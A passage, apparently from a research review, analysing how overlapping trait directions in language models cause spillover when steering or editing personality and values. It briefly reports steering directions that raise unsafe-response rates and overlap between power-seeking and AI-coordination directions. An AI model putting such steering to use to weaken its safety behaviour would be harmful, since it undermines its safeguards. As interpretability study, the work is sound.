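
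The ratio of side effect to intended effect can depend on which trait someone edits. Suppose the honesty direction has length 1, the agreeableness direction has length 0.5, and their cosine is 0.5, so their inner product is 0.25. Adding the honesty direction once raises the honesty reading by 1 and the agreeableness reading by 0.25. Raising the agreeableness reading by 1 requires adding its direction four times, which also raises the honesty reading by 1. It is therefore hard to strengthen a weakly stored trait without a large effect on strongly stored traits that have similar directions.

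### How the ReLU limits spillover

The formula gives a neuron's input before the bias and ReLU. Suppose a neuron reads feature j with a bias of −0.1, and W_j has a cosine of 0.1 with the edited direction. If feature j is inactive, its reading after the edit is ReLU(0.1δ − 0.1), which stays at zero until the edit strength δ exceeds 1. If feature j is active with a value of 0.5, the edit shifts its reading by the full 0.1δ.

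| Feature j | Cosine with the edited direction | Reading without an edit | Reading at δ = 1 | Reading at δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Inactive | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active, value 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Active, value 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A rare feature avoids most of the spillover from an edit because it is usually off. If its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when it is active, an edit of strength 1 whose direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the feature's changes its reading by about 0.001 on average when the feature is active on 1% of inputs, and by about 0.09 when it is active on 90%. A trait that is always active receives almost all of the spillover.

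Even an inactive feature is protected only from moderate edits. Training adjusts the toy model's bias to the interference in its training data, where no feature has a value above 1. Steering can go well beyond the ordinary range. For example, Sun and Zhang added their altruism direction at three times its original length. At that strength, normally inactive features may have nonzero readings.

Steering also turns a rare feature into a dense one. If two independent features form an antipodal pair and each has a density of 1%, they are active together on 0.01% of inputs in ordinary text, so they seldom interfere. Steering towards one of them on every token weakens the other whenever it is active, so they interfere on 1% of inputs, 100 times as often. At a steering strength of 1, the other feature's reading falls to zero whatever its value.

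The ReLU does not reduce interference with a signed trait, because the trait's readout has to stay linear. The full shift, δ times the cosine, therefore reaches later layers on every token.

### Removing a direction

Instead of adding a direction, an editor can remove it by subtracting whatever the activation vector contains along W_i. The reading of feature i becomes zero, and

change in the reading of j = −(reading of i) × (W_i · W_j)

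When an editor removes one trait's direction, the spillover onto other traits varies from token to token, because it depends on the reading of the removed trait, including any interference in that reading. Suppose that only honesty and agreeableness are active, and the cosine between their directions is c. After the editor removes the honesty direction, the reading of agreeableness is (1 − c²) times its true value, or 64% of it when c is 0.6.

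Removing honesty weakens agreeableness even if the speaker shows no honesty, because agreeableness alone produces an honesty reading of 0.6 times its own value, and the removal subtracts that reading. If two features are antipodal or merged, removing one deletes both.

Setting a direction to zero can change the activations more than is needed to remove a concept. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a concept-erasure method of the same name, gives an example with two entries in the activation vector. The first entry is a property unrelated to the concept, and the second is the sum of that property and the concept. The property and the concept each equal −1 or 1. Setting the second entry to zero erases the concept but also removes a copy of the unrelated property, for a mean squared change of 2. Replacing the second entry with a copy of the first erases the concept just as completely, with a mean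 squared change of 1.

Some removal methods guarantee that no linear classifier can predict the concept afterwards, so removing one trait can change another even when their directions are orthogonal. Suppose honesty and agreeableness are orthogonal in the model but have a correlation of 0.6 across speakers. If the method removed only the honesty direction, a classifier could still predict honesty from agreeableness. To prevent this, the method must also remove the part of agreeableness that predicts honesty, which is 36% of its variance. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to keep more of the useful information gave up the guarantee, and it aims to achieve both.

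Carefully removing an unwanted property can work even when a model has learned to rely on it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues on a profession classifier trained on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person inspected the 67 SAE latents in the small model Pythia-70M that most affected the classifier's output, and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the group the classifier did worst on rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off the same number of random latents had no effect. The experiment tested only one task and one shortcut, and the person knew in advance what to look for.

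### Changing the weights

Steering acts while the model runs. An editor can also change the weights permanently. Let A be a weight matrix that turns the activation vector h into an output Ah. A rank-one edit, the simplest kind, replaces A with A + uvᵀ, so that the output becomes

Ah + (v · h) u

The vector v determines when the edit takes effect, and u determines what it adds. To tie the edit to feature i, the editor sets v = W_i. The factor v · h is then the plain reading of feature i. It includes all the interference, because no ReLU filters it. If only feature j is active, with value x_j, the output reading of a feature k changes by

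x_j (W_i · W_j) (u · U_k)

where U_k is the direction of feature k in the output. Spillover can therefore enter in two places.

Suppose a developer edits a model to be more honest when a user asks for feedback. If the feature "the user asks for feedback" has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with "the user is upset", the edit also applies at 30% strength to upset users who haven't asked for feedback. If honesty has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with agreeableness in the output, agreeableness rises 30% as much as honesty wherever the edit applies. For an upset user who hasn't asked for feedback, the two overlaps multiply, so agreeableness rises by 9% of the intended change in honesty.

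The side effects of edits can accumulate. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) analyzes long series of weight edits that update facts in a language model. Each edit can disturb unrelated facts by an amount that depends on how much their representations overlap with that of the edited fact. The amount is zero if the representations are orthogonal. Over many edits, the disturbances build up until the model loses facts that nobody meant to change. Adjusting one trait after another could cause a similar build-up, though the paper deals only with facts.

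### The cost of sparing other traits

An editor can avoid spillover from one trait to another as long as their directions differ. To change honesty by δ and leave agreeableness alone, the editor needs a vector e with e · W_1 = δ and e · W_2 = 0. The shortest such vector is

e = δ (W_1 − cW_2) / (1 − c²)

and its length is δ/√(1 − c²).

| Cosine between the traits | Length of the shortest edit that spares one of them |
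|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00δ |
| 0.3 | 1.05δ |
| 0.6 | 1.25δ |
| 0.9 | 2.29δ |
| 0.99 | 7.09δ |
| 1 | No such edit exists |

Changing one trait without changing another takes only a slightly larger edit when the cosine between their directions is moderate, but the required edit grows without limit as the cosine approaches 1. If the model represents both traits with the same direction at some layer, any edit there that changes one also changes the other. The editor then has to find another layer where the directions differ, or retrain the model.

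A longer edit disturbs other features more. If feature directions are spread evenly through the space, the average squared change in the other features grows with the square of the edit's length. Under that assumption, keeping agreeableness unchanged when its direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the edited trait's direction raises the average for the remaining features by 56%.

Pan and colleagues extend the method to any list of values. Before adding the directions, they multiply the requested changes by the inverse of the Gram matrix. Each reading then changes by exactly the requested amount at any strength. An editor who wants to change only one trait can therefore keep the readings of other traits fixed by listing them with a requested change of zero.

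The length of an edit that changes one trait and holds others fixed depends on the span of the other traits' directions, meaning all the vectors formed by adding multiples of them. If a share s of the target direction's squared length lies within that span, the shortest edit that changes the target trait by δ has length δ/√(1 − s). Holding many more traits fixed may lengthen the edit only slightly. For example, when every pair of traits has a cosine of 0.8, changing one and holding three others fixed takes an edit of length 1.96δ, and holding 39 others fixed takes 2.21δ.

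Some changes require much longer edits when some traits are nearly combinations of others. For the values that Pan and colleagues extracted from a small Llama model, the condition number of the Gram matrix was 24 with four values and 330 with twelve. Its square root is the ratio of the longest to the shortest edit for requests of the same size. The hardest combination of changes therefore needed an edit about 5 times as long as the easiest with four values, and 18 times as long with twelve. If a few components account for most of the variation among trait directions, as Lu and colleagues found, this problem should be common with long lists of traits.

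If the target trait's direction is a linear combination of the directions for the traits an editor wants to preserve, any edit that changes the target also changes at least one of those traits. In the earlier example, agreeableness was the sum of politeness and generosity, and the model stored all three in two dimensions. An editor could raise politeness and agreeableness together without changing generosity, but could not raise agreeableness alone. A third dimension would let the editor raise the agreeableness reading by itself, but the activations would then represent a speaker who is more agreeable without being more polite or generous, which contradicts the definition of agreeableness.

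Nobody has a complete list of features to protect, so Nguyen and colleagues instead measure how large the activations of ordinary text are, on average, along each direction. They give the most weight to changes along the directions with the largest activations. Among all the activation vectors with a given alignment to the target, they choose the one with the lowest weighted change. A trait that is active on most tokens adds more to these averages than an equally strong rare feature, so it tends to receive more protection. Clusters of features also affect the choice, because pushing the activations towards a cluster disturbs many features at once.

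### The total over all features

Protecting a few traits cannot remove all spillover, because some features must overlap when a layer has more features than dimensions. The Welch bound sets a minimum for both the largest overlap and the average.

The Gram matrix of n unit directions has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n. In a space of m dimensions, at most m of them can differ from zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all m are equal to n/m, which makes it n²/m. This sum equals the sum of the squared inner products over all pairs, as *Continuous Welch bounds with Applications* (2021) states the theorem. The pairs include each direction with itself. Leaving those out and dividing by the number of remaining pairs gives

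mean squared cosine ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the minimum mean squared overlap is 0.00023, and its square root is 0.015. An edit of strength δ therefore moves other features by a root-mean-square amount of at least 1.5% of δ, averaged over the possible targets. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the minimum root-mean-square overlap is close to 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions, so a model four times as wide could have overlaps half as large. Liu and colleagues found that mean squared overlaps in their toy networks came close to the minimum when the networks stored nearly all the features.

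This spillover is certain to occur, but it is spread thinly across many features. Over all 100,000 features, the squared changes add up to at least 23δ² on average, compared with δ² for the target. But if only 100 features are active on a given token, and the ReLU keeps the others at zero, the remaining squared changes add up to about 0.02δ².

If the feature directions are as evenly spread as possible, the total squared change across all features, including the target, depends only on the length of the edit. The editor can choose which features to spare, but the others then change more in total. In the example above, sparing a trait at a cosine of 0.6 with the target requires a longer edit, which raises the total from 24δ² to 38δ².

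Diffuse changes of this kind seem to have little effect on a model's apparent character. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a random vector orthogonal to a trait's steering vector hardly changes the scores that classifiers give the text, even when the two vectors are similar in length. It estimates that 86% to 94% of such a random vector falls in directions that do not affect the output, and the rest pushes the text in no consistent direction. Because a vector that points towards another trait is not random, this result does not show that large overlaps between particular traits are harmless.

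*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) stresses that the bound does not identify which pairs overlap or how much harm they do. The bound also restricts traits very little. If 40 traits all had cosines of 0.5 with one another, their overlaps would make up less than 0.02% of the minimum total overlap for 100,000 features. If the model instead gave each of the 40 traits its own dimension, the lowest possible typical overlap among the remaining features would rise only from 0.0153 to 0.0154.

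When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, editing some features will inevitably affect others, but two particular traits need not overlap.

### One edit under three arrangements

Suppose a developer wants to edit a model's honesty without changing its agreeableness or humor. The table compares a model that stores the three traits separately, one that stores them in overlapping directions with a cosine of 0.6 between each pair, and one that has merged them. The table leaves out the effects of biases and ReLUs.

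| | Separate | Side by side | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in each other trait when the developer raises honesty by 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Length of the shortest edit that raises honesty by 1 and spares the other two | 1 | 1.35 | No such edit exists |
| Share of the agreeableness reading left after removing the honesty direction, for a speaker who is only agreeable | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| Strength at which a rank-one edit tied to honesty takes effect when only agreeableness is active | 0% | 60% | 100% |

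When traits are stored side by side, a plain edit to one causes substantial spillover into the others, but the developer can avoid it with an edit about a third longer. Once the traits have merged, the developer can't avoid spillover this way. Separate and side-by-side storage can be hard to tell apart from behavior alone, because a developer who corrects for the overlap may get the same readings as one whose model stored the traits separately.

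Some of the spillover in the side-by-side case may be constructive interference of the kind *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes, with honesty serving as evidence of agreeableness. A developer who wants a blunt but honest assistant would still have to correct for it.

### When a model reads along other directions

These results assume that later layers read each trait along the direction in which the model stores it. Shi and colleagues note that a layer that reads feature j along a separate direction V_j picks up feature i in proportion to V_j · W_i, which can be zero even if W_j and W_i overlap.

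Suppose the directions that store honesty and agreeableness have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but later layers read each trait along a direction orthogonal to the one that stores the other. Adding the honesty direction then does not change the agreeableness reading. The longer edit meant to spare agreeableness subtracts some of the agreeableness direction, so it lowers the agreeableness reading by 0.94δ while raising the honesty reading by 1.56δ.

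The same correction works well if the overlap comes from the extraction method. Suppose the model stores the traits at right angles, but the honest answers used for extraction were also warmer. The extracted honesty direction might then be the true honesty direction plus 0.75 times the agreeableness direction, which also gives a cosine of 0.6. The correction removes exactly the unwanted part. An editor who knows only the cosine cannot tell whether the overlap comes from the model or from the extraction method.

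Pan and colleagues found signs of such a mixture. Their value directions shared a large component, which they interpret as a general shift from neutral to opinionated text. Removing it made steering more selective in the three models they tested. The directions that best detected whether a question involved a value were almost orthogonal to those that best steered the model towards it, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09. This is compatible with the model using separate directions to recognize a value and to express it, but the directions may also differ because a question that involves fairness is not the same as an answer that emphasizes it.

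Later layers may also respond to an edit in ways that inner products at a single layer don't capture. *Spectral Superposition* cites a study of refusal in a small Gemma model in which backup features became active when researchers suppressed others.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested how well cosines predict the side effects of steering in Gemma and Qwen models. In one set of measurements, the cosines predicted none of the variation in side effects. Significant side effects occurred at every level of similarity, so a small cosine did not guarantee that an edit would leave a behavior unchanged. After whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, cosines predicted 16% to 23% of the variation in three models. Most of the variation therefore came from something other than the overlap that these cosines measure.

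## Overlap and spillover measured between trait directions

Researchers have reported cosines of 0.3 to 0.8 between many pairs of trait directions. Crowding alone cannot explain these values, since the Welch bound requires a typical overlap of only 0.01 to 0.02 in models this wide. The side effects of steering vary more. In one test, steering changed a second trait by less than a fifth as much as the target trait, and in another by nine tenths as much.

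### Cosines between the Big Five

Bhandari and colleagues extracted their Big Five directions mainly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each trait they contrasted 5,000 high-trait and 5,000 low-trait texts from a public dataset called Big5-Chat, using the activations at the last token. They then combined the results across layers, giving more weight to layers that separated the two groups well. The directions had these cosines:

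| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.25 | 0.04 | | |
| Neuroticism | −0.55 | −0.41 | −0.46 | |
| Openness | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.68 | −0.48 |

The average overlap between trait directions is 0.39, ignoring signs. The toy models predict that dense, important and independent traits will have directions at right angles to each other, and only conscientiousness and extraversion come close to that.

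Personality traits also correlate in people. *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis of 212 studies, covering 144,117 people, in which conscientiousness had a correlation of 0.43 with agreeableness and −0.43 with neuroticism. The cosines between the corresponding trait directions are 0.33 and −0.41. The similarity in size may be a coincidence, because correlations between people are only a rough guide to the training text and the theory does not predict that a cosine will equal a correlation. The match in sign is more informative, because unrelated features that share space should overlap at random or lean away from each other. These results therefore favor structural over incidental overlap, but they cannot show whether the overlap helps the model, whether the model has partly merged the traits, or whether the texts in the dataset vary in several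 traits at once.

A single shared component, such as social approval, cannot explain the table, even though all ten cosines become positive if neuroticism is replaced by its opposite, emotional stability. If each direction consisted of a shared component plus a part at right angles to everything else, the cosine between two traits would be the product of their cosines with the shared component. Emotional stability has cosines of 0.41 with conscientiousness and 0.46 with extraversion, so the cosine between conscientiousness and extraversion would have to be at least 0.41 × 0.46, or about 0.19. The measured value is 0.04.

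Bhandari and colleagues also found that three principal components explained 93% to 96% of the variance among the five directions in each of four models. Much of that is expected, because three components would explain 60% of the variance even if the five directions were orthogonal and equal in length, or 75% if the analysis first subtracts their average. The cosines in the table imply that between 43% (openness) and 70% (conscientiousness) of each direction's squared length lies outside the span of the other four. An edit could therefore change the reading on one direction and hold the other four fixed, but it would need to be 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as one that lets them change. The table gives no sign that the directions have fully merged, though some of the distinct part could be noise.

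### How much depends on the extraction method

A different method produced trait directions that were nearly orthogonal, with small inner products at layer 18. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, which gave them trait scores and a description for each character. They then prompted the model with the descriptions and ten general questions, recorded its activations, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait's score. The layer 18 directions also separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of each trait, even though the regression had not used those adjectives.

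A simple calculation shows why a difference of averages can produce more overlap than regression. Suppose that a model stores honesty and agreeableness at right angles, and that the two vary equally and have a correlation of ρ in the extraction texts. Honest texts are then more agreeable on average, so the difference between honest and dishonest texts includes ρ times the agreeableness direction. The agreeableness direction picks up honesty in the same way, and the two extracted directions have a cosine of

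2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

| Correlation in the extraction texts | Cosine between the extracted directions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.43 | 0.73 |

A correlation of only 0.2 between honesty and agreeableness in the texts would give a cosine between their measured directions close to the average that Bhandari and colleagues found, even if the model represented the two traits in orthogonal directions. Regression on the individual texts would recover those orthogonal directions, at least without noise, because agreeableness does not help predict honesty once honesty can be read directly.

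Regression can mislead in other ways. If the model stored two traits with a cosine of 0.6 and nothing else varied, regression would return directions with a cosine of −0.6, because each direction subtracts the interference from the other trait. A value near zero would therefore be good evidence of right angles if Frising and Balcells had not averaged the activations of all characters with the same score before fitting, which lets correlated traits affect the directions again. The averaging also left at most 41 data points, the number of different totals that ten items scored from 1 to 5 allow. The activations have thousands of dimensions, so many directions would fit the scores equally well. Part of each fitted direction may reflect chance patterns in the sample, which would push the cosines towards zero.

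Frising and Balcells did not establish that these directions control traits separately. Their steering tests used extraversion, and the direction changed which of ten self-descriptions the model chose, except when the prompt also described a character. It had little visible effect on open-ended answers.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, treated the two ends of each Big Five trait as separate traits, such as calm and nervous. They extracted the ten directions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the usual contrasting prompts. They describe the directions as approximately orthogonal, but several pairs overlap heavily:

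| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.75 |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.64 |
| Nervous and careless | 0.60 |
| Calm and careless | −0.71 |

Some of these values conflict with the table from Bhandari and colleagues, where extraversion and conscientiousness were almost orthogonal. Here, the outgoing direction is strongly aligned with the careless direction. The careless direction in turn points away from calm, so the cosine between outgoing and calm can be at most 0.09. Bhandari and colleagues found 0.46 between extraversion and low neuroticism. The studies differ in their models, texts and trait definitions, and it is hard to say which difference matters most.

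Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Big5-Chat, but trained a classifier for each trait instead of subtracting averages. They too found a strong overlap between extraversion and openness, which suggests that the overlap comes from the model or the texts rather than from the method. Both studies used the same model and dataset, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

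### What steering nervousness did to carelessness

Not every study of personality steering measures side effects. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), for example, steers single Big Five traits through latent features and leaves the effects on other traits to future work. Feng and colleagues did test for them. They added the nervous direction at several strengths, and a second model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for both nervousness and carelessness:

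| Strength of the nervous direction | Nervousness | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

Between strengths 0 and 2, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, a ratio of 0.18. The cosine between the two directions is 0.60, so carelessness would have risen by about 50 points if both scores had increased in proportion to the readings and at the same rate.

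That prediction assumes that a shift of a given size adds the same number of points on both scales. The careless direction's effect on its own trait is a better comparison. At strength 1, it raised carelessness by 81.0 points. If the two vectors are equally long, adding the nervous one at strength 1 shifts the carelessness reading as far as adding the careless one at strength 0.6. If the response were linear, carelessness would then rise by about 49 points, but it rose by only 7.7. For a linear response to produce so small a rise, the nervous vector would have to be about a sixth as long as the careless one.

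There are several reasons why a judge's scores might not follow the readings:

- **The response may not be linear.** The first unit of nervous steering raised nervousness by 33 points and the second by 51. Carelessness may also stay low until the shift passes some threshold, as it would if a ReLU kept small shifts from having any effect.
- **Scores have ceilings.** Steering towards dependable added only 0.2 points, because the unsteered model already scored 93.5.
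- **Later layers affect the result.** At strength 1, careless steering gave a carelessness score of 84.4 at layer 20, but only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25.
- **The shared part may not express the trait.** The careless direction consists of 0.6 times the nervous direction and a perpendicular part with a length of 0.8. If the shared part mostly makes the text sound agitated, the judge may not count it as carelessness.

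The result counts against full merging, because if the traits were fully merged, steering towards nervousness would also have made the model careless. It fits a model that stores the traits in separate but overlapping directions and filters out much of the overlap in later layers. It also fits a model that stores them at right angles, if the prompts used to extract the directions added a shared component to both.

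Feng and colleagues also tested the outgoing and compassionate directions and concluded that the two were causally independent. With outgoing held at strength 1, each unit of compassionate steering moved agreeableness by 5.3 points on average and extraversion by 0.6. That ratio of 0.11 is not far below the 0.18 for nervous and careless, two directions with a large cosine. However, agreeableness started at 91 out of 100 and had little room to rise, which inflated the ratio. The changes in extraversion were also within the margin of error. Outgoing steering had raised extraversion by about 40 points while leaving agreeableness almost unchanged. Ratios between judge scores are therefore a poor way to rank pairs of traits by overlap.

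In another test, the side effects of steering along two directions were additive. Inventive steering raised carelessness by 0.7 points, nervous steering raised it by 7.7, and the two together raised it by 8.4. A linear account predicts this result, but the effect of inventive steering was too small to make this a demanding test.

### Steering two traits at once

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, examined 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They computed each trait's direction as a difference of averages and sorted the traits by their response to steering. A "natural" trait scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering, and the strongest steering added at most 10 points. A "steerable" trait started below 70 and gained at least 10. A trait was "intractable" if it started below 70 and steering barely changed its score, or if the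 method could not produce a usable direction for it.

Zeng and colleagues tested the 171 pairs formed by 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they added both directions at 2.5 times their original length and compared each trait's score with its best score when steered alone.

| Outcome | Definition | Pairs | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | Both scores are at least 50 and neither falls by more than 20 points | 64 | 0.13 |
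| Dominant | One trait scores at least 50 while the other falls by more than 20 points | 67 | −0.02 |
| Destructive | Both scores fall by more than 20 points | 40 | 0.24 |

All 40 destructive pairs consisted of two steerable traits. None of the 51 pairs that included a natural trait was destructive, but this finding depends on only three natural traits out of 19 traits in total.

The pairs with destructive outcomes had the highest average cosine. If their directions had been cancelling each other out, they should have had the most negative cosines. Steering towards both anger and evil, for instance, weakened both traits, even though they seem closely related. Two directions that point the same way add up to a stronger push, which might make the text incoherent, but this can explain only part of the difference. With vectors of equal length, the combined vector is 1.57 times as long as either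 one at a cosine of 0.24, and 1.40 times as long at −0.02. Zeng and colleagues conclude that cosines are useful but not enough to predict how two traits will combine.

The resilience of natural traits fits the prediction that a trait needs no dimension of its own if it hardly varies in assistant replies. Steering another trait would then have little to disturb. The scoring could also explain the pattern. A natural trait scores high without steering, so the second direction has to suppress the model's ordinary behavior to lower that score by 20 points.

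Hoppe and colleagues tried to prevent traits from interfering by training their classifiers in sequence. They trained each new classifier on ordinary activations and on activations already steered by the earlier classifiers at random strengths, so it learned to rely on differences that the earlier steering did not affect. The cosine similarities between the resulting directions fell sharply. The researchers then steered towards high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness at once, and scored each trait from 1 to 5. Higher perplexity means less fluent text.

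| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Separately trained directions | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequentially trained directions | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Sequential training moved the model a total of 3.3 points towards the target across the three traits, compared with 0.7 points for separate training, and it degraded the text less. Less overlap between the directions may not be the only cause. Each direction acts at its own layer, and separately trained directions fail partly because earlier steering produces activations they were not trained on. The poor result at random layers suggests that the choice of layer matters too.

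Bhandari and colleagues, by contrast, found that steering became much weaker when they made all five of their directions orthogonal, so they separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. Some of this loss follows from the geometry. If each direction in their table is made orthogonal to the other four and rescaled to its original length, steering at the same strength shifts that trait's own reading 65% to 83% as much as before. Stronger steering could make up for this.

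Bhandari and colleagues suggest a further cause, which is that some traits depend on shared meaning and removing it pushes the activations into regions the model does not normally use. If so, the overlap is part of how the model expresses these traits, as the structural account predicts. They describe the loss only as substantial, so it is unclear whether it exceeded the geometric loss. The results may also differ because the studies had different goals. Bhandari and colleagues steered one trait at a time, where a shared component can help, while Hoppe and colleagues steered three at once, where the same component can count twice or cancel.

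### Warmth, sycophancy and other values

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, wanted to make Llama 2 7B Chat less sycophantic without making it less warm. They extracted both directions as differences of averages and measured each trait as a percentage:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
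| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, by addition in new coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, by setting values in new coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy by 39 points also reduced warmth by 35 points, a ratio of 0.90. This is the result that most resembles merging. Steering towards warmth left sycophancy almost unchanged, but it also barely changed warmth, so this doesn't show that the effect is one-way.

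The new method describes the activations with one coordinate per trait, changes those coordinates and converts the result back. Ogasawara and colleagues say that this makes the directions orthogonal and separates the traits. But under their formulas, raising one coordinate and converting back adds a multiple of the original trait direction, whose inner product with the other trait's direction is unchanged. Something else, such as a different steering strength, must therefore explain why addition in the new coordinates works better than plain addition.

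Even the best version left warmth 18.5 points below its original level. Ogasawara and colleagues think warmth itself is partly tied to sycophancy. If people see agreement as a sign of warmth, or if agreement raises the warmth score on the test questions, no edit can remove that link.

They also report a correlation of 0.87 between the directions for power and for coordinating with other AI systems. Both directions come from multiple-choice questions where safety training probably discourages the answer that shows the trait. A shared "discouraged answer" component would produce a large overlap even if the model distinguished the two goals. The value directions that Pan and colleagues extracted also seem to overlap heavily. For four values, their condition number of 24 would imply a cosine of 0.85 if the directions were equally long and every pair had the same cosine.

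These few figures cover values much less thoroughly than the other studies cover the Big Five, and they do not include a cosine between honesty and harmlessness. Feng and colleagues provide indirect evidence about harmlessness. They gave steered versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a standard set of harmful requests and measured how often it gave an unsafe response:

| Steering direction | Unsafe responses |
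|---|---|
| None | 25.3% |
| Inventive | 29.8% |
| Careless | 29.1% |
| Nervous | 21.1% |
| Consistent | 20.5% |

The other six directions changed the rate by at most 1.3 percentage points. Nervous and careless had opposite effects, even though the cosine between their directions was 0.60. Similar trait directions can therefore affect a third property differently, which would be impossible if the model had merged them. However, changes of four or five points may be partly due to chance.

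### Explaining the large cosines

Forced packing is the weakest explanation, because it predicts small and mostly negative overlaps, while the reported cosines are large and often positive. A shortage of space could still contribute if it led the model to store related traits in similar directions. None of these studies varied the model's width while keeping its training the same, so they cannot test this.

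Correlations in the training text explain more of the results, including the signs of the Big Five cosines that can be checked against the meta-analysis and the match Geng and colleagues found between human ratings and trait directions. It is harder for them to explain why being outgoing is associated with being calm in some models but not in others. Different models may have learned different patterns, but models trained on similar text should share one this basic.

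A shared component probably contributes as well, and the assistant's usual behavior describes it better than social approval does. Approval fits the overlap between calm and dependable, but not the one between outgoing and careless. Without steering, the model that Feng and colleagues used scored 96 for calm and 94 for dependable, but 45 for outgoing, 13 for nervous and 3 for careless. The directions for calm and dependable may therefore point towards the assistant's default character and the other three away from it, which would explain the signs of all four large cosines. Lu and colleagues found a similar main contrast among traits, running from calm to mercurial. This explanation is speculative and does not cover every trait. Inventive also departs somewhat from the default, but overlaps little with nervous or careless.

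If the shared component is the assistant's default character, the overlap may be real but reveal little about the traits themselves. The model could have one feature for speaking as the assistant and separate features for nervousness and carelessness. Prompts that call for either trait would also change the assistant feature, so the extracted directions would overlap.

The extraction method can therefore create or exaggerate overlap. For example, character names in the prompts explained some, but not all, of the match that Geng and colleagues found. The method's contribution is difficult to separate from that of the training text, because the texts used for extraction tend to contain the same correlations. If agreeable characters are usually conscientious in both sets of texts, the measured cosine can be similar whether the model stores the two traits at right angles or in nearby directions.

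## How far the toy models describe real language models

The arithmetic of overlapping directions applies to language models as much as to toy networks. Predictions about which features will be at right angles, in opposite directions or merged are less certain, because they depend on what the toy networks had to learn. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

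### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model stores and recovers feature values but hardly computes anything with them. A language model has to infer from the text whether a speaker is agreeable, then use the result to choose words. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute the absolute values of more features than it had neurons, and concluded that at least some kinds of computation are possible in superposition. But a language model computes in many steps, and the inputs to each step already contain interference. If the errors build up, the model should tolerate less overlap between features than a network that reads each value once.

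The toy model also reads each feature along the direction that stores it. A language model need not do this, so the cosine between two stored traits may overstate how much one disturbs the other. The toy model's activations are, by construction, sums of known feature directions. In a language model, a later layer may be able to read a property from the activations that was not one of the features added together to form them. In the earlier example, agreeableness is the sum of politeness and generosity. A model could write only politeness and generosity to the residual stream, and a later layer could still read agreeableness along a direction between them. That direction would overlap with both of the others because of what agreeableness means, even though the model had plenty of room for the two features it stored.

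The linear account of steering also assumes that a direction keeps its meaning at any strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found that two vectors can each steer towards a different task while their sum steers towards an unrelated one. Cosines can't predict how the task changes with strength, because they don't depend on a vector's length.

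Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so an ordinary trait direction may behave much more predictably. Still, Zeng and colleagues found that steering towards anger and evil together weakened both. That result is less surprising if later layers can respond so irregularly to combined vectors.

### Errors on inactive features

The toy model's loss counts errors on every feature, and in sparse data most features are inactive on any given input. Much of the pressure to keep feature directions apart therefore comes from having to output zero for inactive features. Pretraining, by contrast, scores a language model only on its next-token predictions, so interference that makes an agreeableness feature look slightly active when it is absent doesn't raise the loss unless it changes a prediction.

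The number of features a network can store depends on the loss. Under the ordinary loss, a linear network with two dimensions stores two features. One experiment instead gave each training example one active target feature and used a loss that counted only the error on that target. With this loss, a linear network with 100 features learned a direction for every one of them. Each feature was then tested by switching it on alone, and it passed if its own reading was the highest. When other features were weakly active on almost every training example, 31 of the 100 passed. When no other features were active in training, more than 50 could pass.

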